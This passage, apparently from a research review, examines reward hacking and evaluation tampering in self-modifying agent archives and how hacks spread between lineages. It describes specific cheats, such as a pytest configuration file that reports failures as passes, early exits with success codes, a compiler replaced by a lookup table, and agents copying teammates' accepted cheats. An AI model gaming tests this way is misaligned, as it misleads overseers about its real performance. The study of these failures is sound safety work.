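Luna flagged 6.3% of the planted benign edits. This false-positive rate doesn't mean that 93.7% of its findings were correct, because the share of correct findings also depends on how common tampering is. The table shows this effect for an auditor with Luna's accuracy on the planted edits.

| Share of edits that are tampering | Share of findings that are correct |
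|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 5% | 38% |

Tampering and benign edits came in equal numbers in the planted pairs. In real changes, tampering is presumably much rarer.

One flagged edit makes the whole iteration count as tampered, so false alarms are also more likely when a change contains many edits. If an honest change had ten edits, each as suspicious-looking as the planted benign ones, and Luna's errors were independent, Luna would flag at least one of them about 48% of the time.

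This example is probably too pessimistic, because the planted benign edits were designed to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits don't. False positives alone would produce the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1.18 findings per iteration only if a typical change had about 19 benign edits that resemble tampering. That seems unlikely in a system that implements one feature at a time, so some of the findings are probably real. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, and if it missed a similar share in the real runs, the counts omit some tampering.

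The weak point of this argument is that it relies on Luna treating natural edits like planted ones. The false-positive test counted only flags on planted benign edits. Any wrong flags elsewhere in the same change didn't affect the rate, because nobody had labelled those parts.

Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand to see whether its performance carried over to real changes. The details are in a supplement, and the main paper doesn't report what share of the findings the inspection confirmed. That share would be more informative than Luna's accuracy on planted edits, especially if the reviewers had also read some changes that Luna had not flagged.

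False positives are a particular problem for the persistence results. A useful edit that Luna wrongly flags is likely to stay in the code, because descendants that lose it tend to score lower. Losing real tampering may not lower scores, so false positives could make up a larger share of the findings in a final agent than in the archive as a whole.

### Evaluation findings in a system with a fixed evaluator

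In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. This is puzzling, because Zhang and colleagues say that agents can't modify the evaluator or the task data. They say they kept these parts fixed partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation.

One explanation is that agents wrote their own evaluation code. Several built tools to record their scores and look for trends. In one case, an agent's paper reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. An earlier modification had added a bias check, which exposed the problem, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. Code like this turns results into judgments, so it counts as evaluation under Wang and colleagues' definition even if it plays no part in the official score. Mistakes in it could still do harm, because agents use these tools to decide what to change next.

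The agents may also have edited copies of the real evaluator. Their initial instruction was to "modify any part of the codebase". Mintlify's *Evolution loop*, a documentation page for the released software, describes each new agent as starting in a fresh container, an isolated software environment that holds the full code repository. The system then applies the edits from the parent's lineage. If the repository includes scoring code, an agent could change that copy, and the edit would appear in its recorded changes even though it might not affect the official score.

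According to another Mintlify page, the search reads each agent's score from a saved report file when it chooses parents. An edit to the code that writes this file would be serious, but an edit to an unused copy of that code would be harmless. Neither the fixed boundaries described in a paper nor a flag from Luna is enough to establish whether the software had a leak. To find out, someone would have to trace a flagged edit through to the report file.

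A third possible cause is that Luna mislabeled some findings, as it often did with the roles of planted edits. Some of the evaluation findings may belong under execution or recording.

Zhang and colleagues revised *Hyperagents* on 3 November 2026. The revision names evaluation gaming as a general risk but doesn't cite the audit or address its findings. The developers of the other audited systems don't appear to have published replies either.

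### Did the findings raise the scores?

Wang and colleagues didn't remove the flagged edits and score the agents again, so the audit doesn't show how much of any agent's score came from tampering. Scores on tasks that the agents never saw during the search give some evidence, because an agent whose improvement came only from tampering with its training scores should do no better on those tasks.

On the 50 to 60 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the best HyperAgents variants raised the median score from 14.0% to 34.0%, a gain of 20.0 points. Zhang and colleagues then tested them on the full benchmark, most of which was not used in the search, and the median rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain of 18.3 points. Because the two gains are similar, a hack that worked only on the search tasks could explain little of the improvement.

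The gap was larger for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 24.0 points on the search tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark. This difference could arise without tampering, because the top score in a noisy search is usually due partly to luck.

HyperAgents also included a more demanding test on simulated robots. During the search, agents designed reward functions to train a robot to walk forward. In the final test, they designed new ones to make it raise its body as high as possible. Jumping works best on the second task, and good walking rewards don't produce it, so an agent couldn't succeed by reusing a stored answer. The median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 achieved by a default reward function that directly targeted the final measure.

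These results make it unlikely that the improvements were mostly fake. They don't rule out a hack in the code that records results, which could inflate scores on new tasks as well as old ones. An agent that really did improve on new tasks could also contain several harmful edits.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the gains from systems that evolve their agent code are unreliable and costly, and transfer inconsistently. Poor transfer isn't evidence of tampering by itself, because it can also come from luck or from overfitting to the benchmark.

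The audit also doesn't contradict the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which reports finding no harmful or malicious behaviour. A careless edit that loses part of a log can break an obligation without malice and without helping the agent. The two findings would conflict only if a flagged edit had done real harm, and Wang and colleagues don't report the effects of individual edits in the main paper.

### Was the archive responsible?

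The longer runs in HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine ended with more findings than AFlow's, which lasted no more than 20 iterations. But the systems also differ in what they can edit and how they choose parents, so we can't tell whether the archive, the length of the run or something else explains the difference. AFlow might have ended with more findings if it had run for 100 iterations.

Comparing versions of the same system would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues left out the restricted versions. They therefore had no matching runs in which each new agent replaced the last, or in which the search always built on the top scorer. They also don't report whether the best agents had more audit findings than other agents in the same archive, which would help show whether selection favours tampering.

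Much of the data for such a comparison already exists. The five HyperAgents runs without an archive started from the same agent and ran for as many iterations as the runs with one, and Zhang and colleagues say that all their experiment logs are public. Someone could run Luna on those logs and check a sample of its findings by hand. Because lineages are much longer without an archive, a fair comparison would measure how likely a flagged edit is to survive each later modification, relative to an unflagged edit in the same run.

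## Can a hack pass from one lineage to another?

The audit by Wang and colleagues followed tampering down a single chain of parents. A hack could spread beyond one lineage if separate branches exchanged code or ideas, and two hacks that arose independently could then end up in the same variant. This depends mostly on what the model that writes each edit can see.

### What the editing model gets to see

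| Route | What the editing model sees | What parent records miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code crossover | The code of two parents | Which parent supplied which lines |
| Examples in the prompt | Past programs, next to the one it is editing | Which example it copied from |
| Shared memory or experience | Notes, logs or edits from other variants | Where a note came from and whether the model used it |
| Access to the whole archive | Any earlier variant it chooses to open | What it opened |

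*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a program search from Sakana AI that uses the first three of these routes. For some edits, the search draws a second program from the archive and asks the model to combine the two. The prompt for an edit also includes some of the best programs and a few random ones as inspiration. At regular intervals, another model summarises what has worked recently and adds its recommendations to later prompts. If the successful programs share a hack, the recommendations may describe it.

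ShinkaEvolve has some barriers to hacks passing between lineages. It takes a parent and its inspirations from the same island, and an island's best program can't migrate to another one. A hack in that program could still spread if a slightly lower-scoring relative with the same hack migrates. ShinkaEvolve also rejects edits to locked code, which OpenEvolve failed to do in the KV cache runs.

Crossover is riskier when scores decide what to combine. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to identify each parent's strong mechanisms from its metrics and combine the strongest. A mechanism that inflates the metrics would look strong. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) finds the problems on which each system prompt did best, then edits the prompt with the best overall score to add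 what worked in the others. A hack that raises a prompt's score on a few problems could be copied this way, even if that prompt scores poorly overall.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a machine-learning engineering system that restricts crossover to programs with a positive stored reward. During training, the developers found that some models shuffled the sample answer file and submitted it as a solution. They had a judge model check each program and give any hack it detected a reward of −0.5. If the search used the same judge, detected hacks couldn't enter crossover, but an undetected hack with a positive reward could.

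The Darwin Gödel Machine uses none of these routes, because each edit draws on only one parent's code and that parent's attempt at one task, even when a round selects two parents. Two hacks from separate branches can't be combined by copying, so one of them would have to arise again in a branch that already has the other. This could well happen, because the same models write the edits in every branch.

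### Agents that can read the whole archive

HyperAgents, the successor system, removes this isolation. Each variant combines a task agent, which attempts the tasks, with a meta agent, which edits the code of both. The meta agent also decides what to improve, instead of relying on a fixed prompt as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. It can read all earlier agents in the archive and their evaluation results. Because the meta agent can edit its own code, a child can also inherit a new way of making edits.

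Zhang and colleagues describe agents that built a memory file and used it to compare generations. In one entry, an agent wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers, at 63%, but too harsh, while generation 64 scored 61% and was better balanced. The agent proposed to "combine gen55's critical reasoning with gen64's balance." If generation 55 had reached 63% by cheating, the file would still have listed it as the best performer, with a method worth copying.

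The entry shows only a plan to combine two variants. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the two generations were on separate branches, or whether an agent later combined the variants successfully.

Editing habits can also transfer between runs. Zhang and colleagues took agents from runs on paper review and robot rewards and had them improve a grader of Olympiad math solutions. They transferred the two parts separately and together, and measured how much the best grader improved within 50 iterations.

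| Parts transferred | Median improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. A flaw in the meta agent, such as a tool that misreads scores, would carry over to the new run in the same way and could affect every agent the meta agent produces there.

### When agents choose the parents

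Zhang and colleagues kept parent selection fixed in their main experiments but let agents rewrite it in a preliminary test. The search began by choosing parents at random. In each iteration, the most recently added agent's code chose parents from the whole archive. The table shows test scores averaged over paper review and robot rewards, with five runs of each version.

| Parent selection | Score |
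|---|---|
| None (the starting agent) | 0.030 |
| Random throughout | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then rewritten by agents | 0.491 |
| Fixed rule designed by the researchers | 0.532 |

The differences between the three searches were not statistically significant. In every run, the agents replaced random choice with a rule that favoured high scorers and gave a bonus to agents with few children. Later versions added bonuses for diversity, recent agents and top scorers.

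An edit to this selection code can affect every lineage, because the code determines which agents in the whole archive have children, whereas an ordinary edit affects only one agent and its descendants. Even a low-scoring agent's edit to the selection code can have this effect if that agent is the newest one that works.

The newest agent's control over parent selection would normally end when the search adds another agent. But suppose its edited rule always picks a parent that contains the same edit. The child inherits the edit, becomes the newest agent, and picks from the same family again. The family would stay in control until a modification happened to remove the edit. Until then, clean agents would stay in the archive but have no new children.

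This could happen without anyone intending it. If a bonus for recent agents were set too high, the newest agent would keep choosing itself, which would have much the same effect. Zhang and colleagues don't report that this happened.

### Groups that share experience

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, argue that isolated branches waste good ideas. Their system keeps an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's but selects two parents at a time and pools their experience:

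1. For each parent, the system collects the edits made to its code, its attempt at a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the result.
2. Both parents receive the whole pool.
3. Each parent's reflection step studies the pool and suggests changes to its tools, prompts or workflow.
4. Each parent edits its own code, which gives two children.

The system ranks possible parents by score × √novelty. Novelty measures how much an agent's pattern of solved tasks differs from those of its four nearest neighbours. A hack that falsely records success on tasks other agents fail could raise both the agent's score and its novelty, and the agent's partner would then see its edits through the pool.

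With the same number of agents, group evolution reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for Weng and colleagues' version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot it reached 88.3%, compared with 68.3%. Weng and colleagues also traced nine tools that had driven the improvements on SWE-bench. The best group-evolved agent had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The best agent from the isolated search had five, and never received the other four, which agents in other branches had discovered.

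This is good evidence that useful changes from separate lineages can come together in one self-modifying agent. Weng and colleagues didn't look for reward hacks, so their results don't show whether harmful changes combine as easily. The best group-evolved agent drew on 17 earlier agents, while the best agent from the isolated search drew on nine. If 5% of agents had a hack, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of these ancestors had one would be 58% for the group-evolved agent and 37% for the agent from the isolated search. However, the later agent might not have adopted the hack.

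One change in the best agent raised its score by 22 points, and the paper's summary describes it only as "Updated tests logic." The change may have made the agent better at testing its own work, but an auditor would want to read an edit like this.

Sharing can also repair damage. Weng and colleagues added bugs to agents and paired each buggy agent with an undamaged one. The buggy agents recovered in 1.4 iterations on average, compared with 5.0 when they evolved alone. Restricting sharing to contain hacks would therefore also slow repairs. Bugs cause visible failures, but a hack can make its carrier look like the better agent of the pair, so it is harder to repair this way.

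### Do models copy a hack they are shown?

Access to a hack matters only if the editing model uses it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that write programs to solve assigned problems.

Researchers first trained small open models to solve programming problems, after giving them documents about how the test software worked. The reward depended on pytest, a common Python testing tool, and the models learned to cheat it. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly added a configuration file that made pytest report failures as passes. Another, based on Gemma-3-12B, mostly ended the test program with a success code before it could record any failures.

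Hu and colleagues then gave other models passing programs from these models as references for new problems. They counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed pytest and failed a stricter evaluator that the trick couldn't affect. The table gives the share of programs that were hacks for some of the 14 models tested.

| Model shown the programs | Configuration file, 3 references | Configuration file, 10 references | Early exit, 3 references | Early exit, 10 references |
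|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 21.4% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.0% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The configuration file spread more easily, probably because it looks like an ordinary part of a test setup. A model's cheating rate may be low because it declined to cheat, because it couldn't work out how, or because of the experimental procedure. After seeing programs with the configuration file, GPT-5.5 cheated in 14.5% to 24.9% of cases where its first attempt failed and it could revise it using the error report.

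Hacks spread through written plans as well as code. When the cheating models wrote plans in plain language for other models to implement, some of those models cheated too. Llama 3.3 70B cheated on 40.9% of problems with the Qwen planner, which could revise its plan after each failure, and on none with an honest planner in the same role. Hacks also spread through a shared memory of past programs and results. An archive that passes on only written advice, such as ShinkaEvolve's recommendations, could therefore spread a hack.

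In the test closest to crossover, a model wrote a final program from four submissions, one of them by a cheating agent. The final program was almost never a hack if at least one honest coder had also passed the tests. When no honest coder had passed, hacks still made it into the final program with several models.

### When a hack grows or dies out

Hu and colleagues also built chains of models in which each model saw only programs written by the previous one. The cheating model took part only in the first step. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions tended to dilute the hacks. On hard problems, where honest solutions were scarcer, hacks persisted in several chains. On these problems, the early-exit hack became more common in Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain.

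Along the way, the programs also acquired comments justifying the early exit, and these became more frequent and persuasive. In the tests with error reports and ten references, Llama 3.3 70B never cheated after seeing the original Gemma programs, but it cheated in 38.1% of cases after seeing programs from the sixth step of Gemini's chain.

They give a condition for growth. Let x be the share of hacks among passing programs, k the number of references shown, θ₁ the chance that a model cheats when exactly one reference is a hack, and u₀ its chance of passing when none is. When x is small, the chance that one of the k references is a hack is about kx, so about kxθ₁ of all attempts become hacks. About u₀ of all attempts pass. Dividing the first by the second gives the new share of hacks:

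x(next) ≈ R × x(now), where R = kθ₁ / u₀.

A rare hack spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. For example, with five references and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.63 if honest attempts pass 80% of the time and 1.67 if they pass 30% of the time. After three steps, a hack that began at 1% would be at about 0.2% in the first case and 4.6% in the second. Even when R is above 1, a rare hack can disappear by chance in a real chain, so it persists reliably only if each model makes enough attempts.

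The formula assumes that a search picks references at random from the passing programs and that models never invent the hack. Archives often break both assumptions. If a search shows high scorers more often, so that a hacked program is s times as likely to appear as an honest one, R is roughly s times larger while the hack is rare. In the first example above, s = 1.6 would bring R to 1. Invention also prevents a hack from dying out. If newly invented hacks made up 1% of passing programs at each step, the hack's share in the same example would settle at about 2.7% instead of zero.

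### One accepted cheat in a shared record

In the second study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) examines what happens when agents see how the system treated a teammate's cheat. The paper reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to special-case test inputs and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' programs, where programs that passed the visible tests were labelled "accepted".

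Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record had any entries. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepted programs that passed. The next table shows the effect of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
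| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models that copied most often in Hu and colleagues' study, so an archive's exposure to this kind of spread may depend heavily on which model writes its edits.

Rejecting a cheat did not always prevent later ones, since a rejected program still shows other agents how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

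An honest agent's warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. When a teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% cheated if it was labelled as accepted. In a separate experiment with unlabelled programs and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after two warnings. A warning had almost no effect when it was a note in the record, above the honest agent's own program.

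Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

These rates are probably near the upper end of what an archive would produce, because no honest program could pass the faulty test. That makes u₀ close to zero and R very large in Hu and colleagues' formula. In most archives, honest variants can also score well.

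A more basic difference is that the agents in both studies copied tricks into programs they submitted, while their own code stayed the same. In an archive of self-modifying agents, a copied hack could become part of an agent's own code, and the agent's descendants would then inherit it without needing to see it again, but neither study tested this.

One of Vaid's results suggests that cheating carries over less through notes than within a conversation. The rate of cheating on a second problem in the same conversation was 70% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A variant in an archive also starts fresh on each task, so what it inherits depends on what its ancestors wrote into its code or memory. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory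 has lasting effects.

### Inheritance through memory

An agent can pick up bad behavior from its own memory even if nobody has put a cheat there. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on SWE-bench for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt.

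They also gave seven models records of past actions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the ratings those actions had earned. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models chose actions that had earned high ratings but harmed the user or the business. No model did this without the records, so the models learned this form of reward hacking from memory.

An agent's behaviour can change suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service rounds, the agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average rate of such behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%.

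Shao and colleagues studied memory within one agent, not exchange between lineages, but another of their experiments is more relevant to borrowing code. They hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked models to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time, though an instruction to check for safety first raised this to 69.0%. A meta agent that takes a useful tool from another branch may be just as unlikely to notice a harmful edit inside it.

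### Have two hacks ever combined?

No published study appears to document a variant that combines two reward hacks from different lineages. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' audit, which reported several tampering findings in each of the best HyperAgents variants, but these had accumulated along one chain of parents.

Some of those edits could still have come from other branches. A HyperAgents meta agent can read the whole archive. If it copied an edit from an unrelated variant, the audit would record a new finding in the child. Comparing the text of edits across branches might reveal some copies, but models can also reimplement a trick. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

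A lineage could combine hacks much faster by copying them from other lineages. Suppose a hack appears in one edit out of 100. A lineage that already has a different hack would need 100 edits on average to find this one independently. If its editing model has access to another branch with the hack and copies it in a third of its edits, the lineage would need about three.

Researchers could directly test whether a hack passes between lineages by slightly changing Weng and colleagues' repair experiment, which added a bug to one agent in a pair. They could instead add a different hack to each agent, let the pair share experience for several rounds, and check whether any child has both hacks. Running the same agents without sharing would show how often a child develops the second hack independently.

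## Can selection reduce hacking along a lineage?

Agents with a reward hack gain descendants because the hack raises the score used to choose parents. If a search chose parents by a score that the hack couldn't raise, these agents would lose this advantage, and agents that cheat less might be chosen more often. In experiments by researchers at Weco AI, which develops AI research agents, hacking got worse in searches that selected by a score the agent could see, and became less common in one run that selected by a hidden score.

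### Selecting by a visible score

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the agent can run them while it works. The held-out tests check the same features in combination, and the agent never sees them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test would do both in a single query. The measure of hacking is the gap between the two results:

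Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

One task was to write a C compiler. During the search, the agent produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" only looked up each program's stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

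Such blatant cheating was rare. Most large gaps came from programs whose features worked separately but failed when combined, which may only mean that the agent wasn't good enough to build the whole system. Even a C compiler that Claude built under human supervision, outside SpecBench, had a gap of 14.5 points, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. So Δ measures how far the visible score overstates a program's quality, whether or not the agent cheated.

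In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues report an earlier study of how the problem develops during a search. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent's visible score was the speed of a GPU kernel running by itself. The private test used the kernel in training a whole model. They counted a result as a hack if the kernel was faster by itself but failed in training or didn't speed it up. By this rule, 73.8% of the kernel results were hacks. On ten programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench, where the private test used more cases, the figure was 46.8%.

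More searching made the kernel results less trustworthy. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this amplification, meaning that selection can make a scoring error matter often even if the original model rarely exploited it.

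### Selecting by a private grade

AIDE², the system that improves a research agent by always editing the best version so far, uses one score to guide the agent and another to judge it. Srikanth and colleagues describe two nested loops:

1. An inner agent receives a program and a public score. It edits the program repeatedly to raise that score until it has spent a fixed number of dollars.
2. The agent submits one solution, and the system scores it on private data that the agent has not seen.
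3. The average of these private scores over all tasks is the agent's grade.
4. An outer agent reads the earlier agents and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one.
5. If the rewritten agent gets a higher grade, it becomes the new best. Otherwise the search continues from the old one.

In symbols, the grade of an agent *a* on *T* tasks is

g(a) = (1/T) Σₜ r_priv(x̂ₜ),

where x̂ₜ is the solution it submits for task *t* and r_priv is the private score. An agent that overfits its solutions to the public score gains nothing from it here. The fixed budget also means that a rewrite can't win by spending more.

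In the run described earlier, seven accepted rewrites raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The final agent beat the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites rejected after private grading had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a search using the public score would have accepted them. They weren't necessarily hacks, since luck or ordinary overfitting can also raise a public score without raising the private one.

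The inner agent can't see the grade, but the outer agent can, and it could gradually fit its rewrites to the private tasks. The grade is also noisy. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, and the seven accepted rewrites gained only about 0.011 each on average, so one or two of those gains may be due to chance.

### Fewer hacked kernels

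To find out whether the new agents also cheated less, Srikanth and colleagues tested them on GPU kernels, which were not among the tasks used for selection. Each agent tried to make kernels run faster in isolation. The researchers then inserted the kernels into training loops for a language model, an image model that also uses the transformer design, and an older type of image model. This gave 38 pairs of a kernel and a training loop, and they averaged the results over three attempts. A pair counted as a hack if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

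The table converts the published percentages into counts and adds a 95% confidence interval for each rate, treating the pairs as independent.

| Agent | Hacks out of 38 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 21 | 55% | 40–70% |
| Best agent at step 47 | 15 | 39% | 26–55% |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 12 | 32% | 19–47% |
| Human-built agent | 15 | 39% | 26–55% |

The drop from 21 hacks to 12 is suggestive, but the intervals overlap. All the agents faced the same pairs, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many pairs changed in each direction, which Srikanth and colleagues don't report. If nine pairs improved and none got worse, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time. If fifteen improved and six got worse, it would do so about 8% of the time. The same kernel can also appear in more than one training loop, which would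 make the test less informative than one with 38 separate kernels. The final agent hacked on only three fewer pairs than the human-built one, a difference too small to show that it hacks less.

An agent could also lower its hack rate just by speeding up fewer kernels, because only a kernel that is faster by itself can count as a hack. Srikanth and colleagues don't say how many kernels passed the 1.02 threshold. If the test timed the whole training loop, it could count a real speedup as a hack. When an operation takes up 10% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 5% faster, so most of the kernel's own speedup seems to vanish.

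The rates aren't comparable with the 73.8% in the earlier study, because that study used different models, allowed 100 steps instead of 20, and counted a kernel as a hack only if training didn't speed up at all.

### Why might hacking have fallen?

Srikanth and colleagues didn't test which rewrites reduced the hacking. One plausible cause is an instruction that the final agent adds to every request for code, reminding the model that a private test will score the solution and telling it to prefer robust, general approaches.

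The earlier study by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a prompt could produce an effect of this size. They had agents pause during the search to check their own work for signs of hacking. On kernels, two of the four versions of this check reduced the hacking rate from 78.5% to about 60%, while the other two made almost no difference. On the contest problems, the version that ran after each improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. If the instruction caused the drop in AIDE², the agent might not hack less on other kinds of task.

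The final agent may also have cheated less because it was better at the work. An agent that can write a fast kernel has less to gain from writing one that only looks fast. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, although even the strongest had some. *DarwinX*, which describes another search over agent code, reports a similar pattern on the WebArena-Infinity benchmark. After its developers removed invalid successes, the starting agent's score fell from 53.0 to 43.5, while the evolved agent's fell only from 94.4 to 93.0. Nearly a fifth of the starting agent's successes were invalid, compared with about 1.5% of the evolved agent's.

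None of this establishes that the private grade was responsible. Testing that directly would require running AIDE² again from the same starting agent, selecting by the public score, and giving the resulting agents the same kernel test. Srikanth and colleagues tested three agents from one run's lineage and did not report hacking rates for agents from their two other runs.

AIDE² also isn't an open-ended archive, because only its best agent becomes a parent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent like the one that hacked 21 pairs would remain eligible to be a parent throughout the run. The hacking rate could then fall along the winning lineage without falling across the archive.

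### The broken scoring script

The final agent of AIDE² also contains a repair to the evaluation. On one task, a bug made the script that calculated the private score crash if a solution failed a single test case, and the solution then failed every case. The agent's patch stops one failed case from causing the others to fail. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it.

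However, this bug lowered scores, so there was little to exploit. The patch would have raised the agent's own score whenever a solution passed some cases and failed others, so selection favored keeping it. A bug that gave full scores would be a harder test, because fixing it would lower the agent's score and the search would reject the fix.

The patch also makes the grades harder to compare, because agents with it were scored more leniently on that task than agents without it. Part of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 may therefore come from the patch. Srikanth and colleagues don't explain how the patch reached the scoring script. If an agent's code could change how the system calculated the private score, a different edit could have inflated that score even with the test data hidden.

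This edit made the measurement more accurate, but an auditor who didn't know about the bug could reasonably flag it as tampering, since it changed how scoring works and raised the agent's grade.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

If a search raised its scores only by exploiting particular tasks, its agents should do no better on other tasks. AIDE²'s final agent beat the starting agent on all four outside benchmarks and matched or beat the human-built one. In one benchmark, agents had to improve a weather-forecasting program, a kind of task not used in selection. The final agent improved the program's forecasting score by 0.793, compared with 0.262 for the starting agent and 0.404 for the human-built one.

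The Darwin Gödel Machine passed a similar test when its best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the first agent's share. An agent that had evolved on Polyglot itself solved 30.7%, so the SWE-bench agent achieved almost nine-tenths of the same improvement without evolving on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with the best Polyglot agent solving 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues see both results as evidence of general skills, though the transfer to Polyglot supports this better than the transfer to SWE-bench.

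Several studies from 2026 found that evolved agent code transfers less well. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) split Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, into one part for the search and another for a final test. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran searches on one programming benchmark and tested the evolved code on another, DeepSWE. The table compares these results with those of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

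| System | Tasks used in the search | New tasks | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| AHE | 45 Terminal-Bench tasks | 34 other Terminal-Bench tasks | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta-Harness | 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks | DeepSWE | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| TransHarness | The same 100 tasks | DeepSWE | 73.2% | 76.4% |

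Part of the difference is that the Darwin Gödel Machine started from a weak agent. A strong agent has fewer failures to fix and more successes to lose. Xia and colleagues write the change in the success rate as

change = (1 − p)r − pq,

where p is the starting agent's success rate, r is the chance that the new code fixes a task the agent used to fail, and q is the chance that it breaks a task the agent used to solve. At p = 73.2%, the new code helps only if q is less than about 37% of r. Meta-Harness and TransHarness fixed failed tasks about equally often, adding 12.7 and 13.0 points. The difference was in the tasks they broke, which cost Meta-Harness 16.8 points and TransHarness 9.7.

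The variety of tasks in the search matters too. With only 25 or 50 source tasks, TransHarness also did worse than the starting agent. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), agent code that had evolved on just three tasks helped on related tasks and with a different model, but gave no clear benefit on unrelated tasks. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports transfer to some new benchmarks but not others.

Other results are more encouraging. *Raven* (2026) reports gains on unseen tasks from all seven benchmarks in one set of experiments, with a maximum of 15.4 points. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a search that accepts only edits that aren't specific to particular tasks. Its agent solved 60.4% of 450 unseen tasks, compared with 54.7% for AHE, the method that gained nothing on Terminal-Bench. Overall, the evidence suggests that evolved agent code can transfer to unseen tasks, but gains on the search tasks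 are a poor guide to how much will carry over.

### Hacks that pass a held-out test

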